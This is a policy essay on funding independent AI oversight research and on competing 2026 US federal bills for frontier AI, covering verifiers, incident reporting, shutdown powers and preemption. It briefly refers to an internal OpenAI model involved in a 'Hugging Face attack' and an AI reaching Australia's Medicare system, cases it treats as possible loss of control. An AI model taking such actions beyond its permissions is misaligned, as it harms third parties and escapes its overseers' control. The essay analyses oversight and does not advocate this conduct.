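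The award is $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it covers management and coordination but not research or new hardware. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource. Without funding on that scale, researchers get whatever computing power agencies and companies are willing to lend. The programme's goals include making AI more secure and easier to interpret, so work that helps oversight is eligible.

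### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and put the Energy Department in charge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 278 selected projects and commitments from more than 15 agencies. The announced challenges include childhood cancer, the power grid, new materials and the design of weapons components, but not testing the claims of frontier developers. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes 12 larger projects that share $159 million and cover subjects such as fusion, rare earths and chip design. None of these is to test developers' claims either.

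Much of the early money was not new. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of the first $614 million or so in awards and planned awards came from the Energy Department's regular budget. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood says the department took money from existing research programmes, relabelled it and made the same programmes compete for it.

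FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission, and temporary funding at 2026 levels runs out on 11 December. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, about three times the $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) announced from all its partners in July.

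The mission also relies on companies for its computers. AMD helped pay for Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, half of Lux's computing time goes to Genesis projects and half to AMD and paying partners. Those partners must buy at least the equivalent of about 320 chips running continuously for six months, more than most university groups could afford. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

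Genesis could still help oversight indirectly, by training public scientists to work with large models and giving them the computers they need. If CAISI needed to repeat a developer's experiment, the national laboratories would be an obvious place to ask.

### British supercomputers and alignment grants

Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation that found 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. Capacity was sufficient at first, but a government fund has since begun giving start-ups time on them, and demand is starting to exceed supply. A separate study estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand for advanced computing.

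The government plans to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. In *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced £36 million for the first step, which uses AMD chips available free to researchers and start-ups.

Britain also pays specifically for alignment research, through UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The project funded 60 of these applications, in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services also provides computing power, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Of the three programmes, this one contributes most directly to oversight, because it pays people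 outside the companies to work on the problems that safety claims are about. But its entire £27 million is only about 11% of the cost of the first two British supercomputers.

### When researchers checked a company's claim

In one of the clearest cases of its kind, a publicly funded institution tested a company's claim about a medical model. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a model that warned doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic kept the model's workings private but reported an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

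Researchers at the University of Michigan, a public university, compared warnings from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Their 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that the model scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the warning level the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study's methods but later revised the model.

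A later study tested Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had said approached human accuracy in English. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and her colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from a collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which includes many speakers with language disorders. *Careless Whisper* (2024) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's claim about average accuracy, but it reveals a kind of error that an average hides and that a careful human typist would hardly ever make.

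Both teams knew the right answers from reliable records that did not come from the company, and both tested products already in use. Neither condition holds for a secret research model, so this method would not have helped with OpenAI's agents in May 2026.

### Donated chips, credits and models

Companies that donate computing power or models can influence research by choosing which subjects to support, even if they never ask to see a draft. Two companies chose worthwhile subjects when the National AI Research Resource began. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI, and Anthropic offered access for ten researchers working on climate change.

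Credits also limit which methods researchers can use. They usually buy only black-box access. The company can change or retire the model halfway through a study, and the researcher must follow its terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Some questions are therefore hard to ask with donated credits:

- whether a determined attacker could get dangerous help from the donor's own model
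- whether the model hides abilities that only its weights would reveal
- whether a published result still holds a year later, if the company has withdrawn the model
- how easily a rival could copy the model by training on its answers, since developers' terms commonly restrict that use

Chips leave researchers much freer. Once AMD's processors are installed in a public laboratory, AMD cannot easily stop a scientist from using them to study an unwelcome question. Cash paid into a fund that a public body controls is better still. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that the money will not affect which projects are chosen. The assurance is believable because UK AISI oversees the selection, though the people running a fund that comes to rely on such gifts may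 hesitate to offend the donor.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend more heavily on donors. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £100 million of public money for the lab and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. The lab will work on detecting biological threats, and the best available models are useful for that. But if its scientists noticed that one of those models gave dangerous help with a pathogen, they would have to report on a company that supplied much of the lab's resources.

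The Genesis Mission involves companies even earlier. Lockwood writes that its research proposals essentially had to include an industry partner, with a legally binding letter of commitment. An executive quoted in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes contributions as an investment, after which "the revenue will flow". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires policies on trade secrets and strict vetting of users. These rules are sensible for nuclear laboratories but awkward for a scientist who wants to publish a critical test of a partner's model.

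None of these accounts describes a donor blocking a study. Donors' influence is probably greatest before a study begins, when a researcher chooses a topic that won't endanger next year's computing credits. Hatheway similarly argues that reliance on corporate computing shapes which questions researchers ask. This influence is very hard to measure because there is no record of the proposals researchers decide not to write.

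### Testing a model without permission

Researchers who pay for their own access still face legal risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but a later administration could change that policy, and companies can still sue. The policy was also written with security flaws in mind, so it less clearly covers tests of whether a chatbot discriminates or deceives its users.

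In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks, so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Librarian of Congress refused after the US Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms of use and account suspensions, which an exemption would not remove.

A company can suspend a researcher's account without going to court, cutting off access in the middle of the work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not protect only friendly researchers.

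Criminals might pose as researchers, but registering projects in advance would make that harder, and researchers could send dangerous findings to the developer before publishing. A government could protect this research without a new law by refusing donated credits unless the company agrees not to punish funded researchers for honest tests. NSF and UK AISI might lose some credits, but the ones they kept would be more useful for oversight.

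### A CERN for AI?

Some researchers and politicians want a large public laboratory for AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund together. It would hire leading scientists and own enough computing power to train frontier models. Officials would then have advisers with the skill and equipment to produce a company's results themselves.

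It would be expensive. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has estimated that a European version would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that Argonne wants a centre with 100,000 chips and expects the first phase alone to need at least $6 billion over 18 months. That sum would pay for the Alignment Project more than 160 times over. Argonne hopes to raise it privately, with Nvidia as a main partner, but investors would expect something in return, and owing them that much would limit the laboratory's independence.

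A big laboratory would also be slow to set up. CERN approved its largest machine in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. Computing centres are much quicker to build, and the British evaluation called the speed at which Dawn and Isambard-AI were set up "remarkable". But several governments would first have to agree on a site, a budget and who controls the results, while the companies kept releasing models every few months.

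CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. It is easy to promise openness in particle physics because nobody can use a new particle to attack people. A public laboratory with a frontier model would have to keep the weights secret to prevent misuse, as companies do. It could publish far more than companies do about its methods and mistakes, since it would have no product to protect, but governments might classify the most interesting findings.

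The most serious objection is that a public laboratory could add another competitor to the race. Politicians who had spent €30 billion would want it to beat the companies, and the companies might speed up in response. Supporters can reply that a laboratory could concentrate on safety and stay a little behind the frontier. That would reduce the danger but weaken the case for spending so much, because researchers can already download models that are not far behind, such as GLM-5.2. University groups can study its weights on a machine like Isambard-AI. Their findings might not apply to a particular American model, but the methods they develop often would.

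For oversight, grants and shared computing are therefore the better way to spend the first billion. They start sooner, support many independent groups and do not require anyone to train a more powerful model. Britain seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes its approach as grassroots funding by a country that knows it cannot outspend the technology giants.

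Grants end after a few years, and the best researchers may then leave for industry. Hatheway's network of institutes, with stable funding and their own computers, would be a good compromise. It could keep experienced staff and run some medium-sized training experiments at a small fraction of the cost of a CERN.

### What funding cannot do

Research grants do not give their recipients access to a company's internal records. A well-funded university can test released models, study the internals of open ones and disprove published claims, but it cannot read OpenAI's incident logs, find out what an unreleased model has done or check whether managers ignored a warning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw only the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and a larger budget would not have entitled them to more.

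Companies used to publish more. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published important results on how models improve with size in 2022. They want companies to resume publishing general science voluntarily, and would legally require them to disclose how they manage risk.

A law could also give researchers direct access to company records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain internal data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act gives researchers a similar right to a frontier developer's records.

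## Competing designs for a federal law

A nationwide right for outsiders to see AI developers' records would require an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Several proposals for one appeared in the summer of 2026. They differ mainly on who should check the companies, whether anyone could stop a model's release, and what would happen to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

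### The bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft includes rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verifiers, as well as chapters on subjects such as workforce training. It would also have restricted state AI laws for three years through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft.

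On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and the bill's referral to two House committees. Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details below therefore come from the July bill.

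The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto and the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan could probably pass a stronger bill through the new House without Obernolte, but she would still need Republican votes to make it law.

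### What developers would have to disclose

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ computing operations. It then adds duties according to a company's size over the previous three years:

- Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
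- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verifier licensed by the government.

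The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Under the state laws, companies write their own standards. A company that redacted a document for publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, whereas the states let the company keep the full text to itself. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

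The bill also defines an incident better. The state laws count stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. Under it, OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that its AI's access to Australia's Medicare system was not reportable. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary once it had good reason to believe it had lost control of the model. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could still have disputed that it had lost control.

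One provision, which seems to be a mistake, would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it to cover dangerous models trained more efficiently.

### Licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, much as Illinois will require, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, which gives the company less chance to negotiate over the wording. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to decide whether the plan was adequate. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could challenge a redaction.

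Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a verifier could approve a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, if they expected $20 billion in benefits. This is a strange test for catastrophes because the victims may not be the people who benefit. It also allows more danger the more profitable a model looks, and the developer will usually supply the estimate of benefits.

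The company would also choose its verifier. The bill counters this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

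This protection exists because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any firm small enough to specialise in this work, but it removes one of the few penalties for carelessness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, suggests a better arrangement, in which verifiers might have some protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, but would lose it as the public came to rely on the verifiers alone.

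### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

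These rules would have improved on the government's treatment of Anthropic in June, because Commerce would have had to state its basis for shutting down Fable. But those controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could have begun and ended while still provisional. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, but they could probably still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence.

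### OpenAI's plan and its critics

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, proposes that Congress adopt the core requirements that the three state laws share and then override state laws on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The company would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

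OpenAI defends this design by arguing that the most serious risks are national or international, and that a single set of rules would give companies certainty. It adds that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper, and it does not want reviews to discourage companies from releasing models in small steps, which it considers beneficial. It also says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

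These reasons are respectable, but they also suit OpenAI, which would gain protection from stricter state laws and keep the final decision on every release. OpenAI's incident-reporting plan covers only deployed models, so it would have excluded the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack a month later.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan specifies the preemption of state laws much more fully than the ways of measuring risk or the organisations that would assess it. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no established supply of certified assessors. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but building the replacement would take years, and companies might be subject to neither in the meantime.

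Khan also points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its proposals on evaluation and whistleblowers depend on the term. Definitions can take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. She adds that CAISI's evaluation would matter only if CAISI could keep up with every release, since companies need not wait for a late evaluation. With only about five frontier companies to assess, government examiners might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

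The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this criticism. It defines catastrophic risk and would require officials to consult the public before making rules. But large developers would not need a framework until a year after the law passed, and the sponsors' summary mentions no similar delay for preemption. If preemption took effect immediately, California's rules could lapse long before the federal ones began.

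### Anthropic's change of position

In 2025 Anthropic asked for much less regulation than it does now. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required large developers to write a safety framework, publish it with a system card for each new model, and certify that they had followed it. Nobody outside the company would have verified that claim. An attorney general could have sought penalties, but only after giving the company 30 days to correct the violation. The plan covered weapons of mass destruction and harmful autonomous behaviour, but did not list cyberattacks by people misusing a model.

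Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic released a framework that Khan describes as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release, which is the most important difference from OpenAI's plan. Two days later, the government shut down Anthropic's newest models without any such procedure.

Anthropic's position is more credible because it goes against the company's short-term interest, though a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can. The comparison with aviation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the value of a power to block releases depends on how much the examiners know. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but did not know enough about the plane to do so.

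### Government examiners first

Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners. Standing teams like those that supervise large banks would inspect each developer, while other officials tested its models. Private verifiers could join later if enough good ones existed, but the government would still do some examinations itself. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay the verifiers. The plan would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer and rotate both verifiers and government teams.

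This design is the most independent of the detailed ones and the hardest to staff. It depends on the government recruiting and keeping experts, which CAISI has struggled to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps those of a national laboratory.

The plan also asks for more information about automated AI research than the other proposals do. Every quarter, a developer would report figures such as how much of its computing power went to AI systems working on their own and what share of those systems' output a human had checked. It would also report any major change within four business days. American companies already file financial reports in much the same way. The government would keep most of the figures secret but publish summaries on safety and oversight. Fist and colleagues would legally require companies to disclose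 only how they manage risk.

In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | OpenAI | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
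|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger companies | The most capable models and large developers; no figures | Developers with a model of at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs |
| Public disclosure | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits | Much the same, plus CAISI's findings | Frameworks, model reports, regular risk reports |
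| Confidential disclosure | Incidents; internal risks; full text of redacted documents | Measurements of recursive self-improvement | Quarterly figures on automated research |
| Who verifies | Auditors and licensed verifiers | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | Government examiners, possibly joined by private verifiers |
| Who can stop a release | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Only the developer | Named senior officials, then a court |
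| State laws | Overridden on transparency, audits and incidents | Overridden on the same risks | Stronger state laws survive |

### Regulating models or regulating companies

A law can apply to any model above a technical threshold or to any company above a certain size. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for the second approach. They would base coverage on facts about a company, such as its spending on AI research. Computing power is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model is, and many risks come from how a company works rather than from one finished model.

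A large developer could use its best model to help train a much smaller one that specialises in designing viruses. The small model might need only a hundredth of the computing power at which a law based on models would apply, so that law would miss it. Regulating the company instead would cover everything the developer built.

A start-up with no sales might spend $300 million to train one model above the threshold and use it only internally. A law for companies that spend $1 billion would not cover the start-up, but a law based on models would.

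The American proposals mix the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act would require the start-up to report incidents, but not to have a framework, undergo an audit or send regular reports on internal use. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation has no revenue test, so it would cover the start-up fully if the start-up spent at least $100 million in one year. Neither proposal clearly covers the small virus model, because both define regulated models by computing power. A good remedy would be to use company size to decide which companies must open their records, and then require those companies to assess any model with dangerous abilities, however small.

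### What would happen to state laws

The July bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. The word "new" might let California argue that its existing law survives, but the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind they mean to override.

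The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act targets a handful of very similar ones. The act would save companies some duplicate paperwork, but its benefit would be far less than $600 billion.

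Opponents worry that preemption would limit what states can do. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the present minimum into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote in February to oppose it. He called three years "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

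According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the nation's governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already supervise. This division would leave catastrophic risk mostly to Congress, so it only makes sense if Congress addresses that risk.

Trahan's revised bill would set a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state law might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of the federal 72, but only for incidents that injured someone. That law would be stricter than the federal one on timing but looser on coverage. Americans for Responsible Innovation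 offers a clearer test, under which obeying a federal rule counts as obeying a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States would keep the rest of their laws.

The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such protection. California's whistleblower rules may remain in force, since they are not among the subjects the bill reserves for the federal government, but they would not protect employees in other states.

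### What the Constitution allows

A law that requires AI companies to get permission before releasing a model could conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are less clearly speech, because people can run them but cannot read them. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. The Supreme Court has not settled either question.

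If a release did count as speech, officials would need to follow strict procedures to stop one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing scheme because the censor could ban a film and leave its exhibitor to fight the ban in court. The Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. The 72-hour order proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation closely follows this procedure. The FRONTIER Act also makes the government prove its case, but only if the company asks for a hearing, so the Act would be easier to challenge. Neither proposal would need to meet the *Freedman* standard if courts saw it as a limit on dangerous conduct, such as letting agents loose on other companies' servers.

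Compulsory disclosure is legally safer, though courts may still block some of it. Governments can usually require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The reports on "harmful manipulation" that Americans for Responsible Innovation would require might raise the same problem, although a report on whether a model can attack a power grid is unlikely to.

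The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the property protected by the Fifth Amendment can include trade secrets. A government that promises to keep a company's secrets and then publishes them may therefore have to compensate the company, which is another reason to send sensitive details to an agency in confidence. Congress would also need to grant any licensing power explicitly, because in recent years the Supreme Court has refused to let agencies claim powers of great economic importance under vague or old statutes.

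### When officials use their power against a company

A regulator who can stop a model can also use that power to punish the company that made it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit proceed against the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The NRA said she had pressed insurers to drop the group because she disliked its politics. The same department will soon receive New York's reports on frontier AI.

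Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration when the White House forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic employee. About two months later, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the shutdown, but the process was too secret to rule it out. Officials can also favour a company. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate its chief executive, while lawmakers were pressing for new investigations of chip exports to China.

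### The case for partnership first

Supporters of partnership can point out that it is faster than legislation. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal systems about a month after promising to admit outside evaluators. If officials took the full 180 days to write the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, no company would need a verifier until about 18 months after the law passed.

Partnership also gives governments access to expertise they lack. A rule written today would have to rely on immature measurements, and companies might spend years meeting a standard that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers can first develop better tests, which Congress could then write into law.

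Engineers may also speak more freely to an evaluator they trust than to an official whose notes could be used in court, though Congress can reduce that problem by limiting how prosecutors and litigants use what a company reports.

The weakness of the case is that the company decides when the partnership ends. Partnership also needs a deadline. Without one, the need for better measurements can justify delaying regulation indefinitely, especially if the companies that hold the evidence would rather not be regulated.

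### The case for binding control first

A law treats competitors equally. Under voluntary oversight, a company that delays a model for testing loses money to one that doesn't, so the most careful companies lose the most. If every developer had to admit examiners, none would lose an advantage by doing so. A law would also cover start-ups that never signed a pledge.

Examiners with a legal right of entry can return even if they displease the company, whereas METR depends on developers' goodwill for access. Public examiners could still be too friendly with the company, as supervisors were with Silicon Valley Bank, but the company could not end the inspection.

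Binding rules would also restrain the government. In 2026 officials stopped one company's models with a confidential letter and delayed another's with a request. These cases contradict what critics of regulation often assume, that companies would be free to release what they like without a new law. A law could make officials publish their criteria, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court. The danger that an administration will punish its enemies is therefore a reason to limit a law carefully, not only a reason to oppose a broad one.

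The strongest objection to a federal law is that it would give a hostile administration another weapon against AI companies. This is true of a law that lets officials block any model they consider unsafe, but much less so of one that gives examiners access to records and requires a court's approval to keep a model off the market. The second kind of law could also take effect before measurements are perfect, because examiners can read incident logs before anyone agrees on how to measure loss of control.
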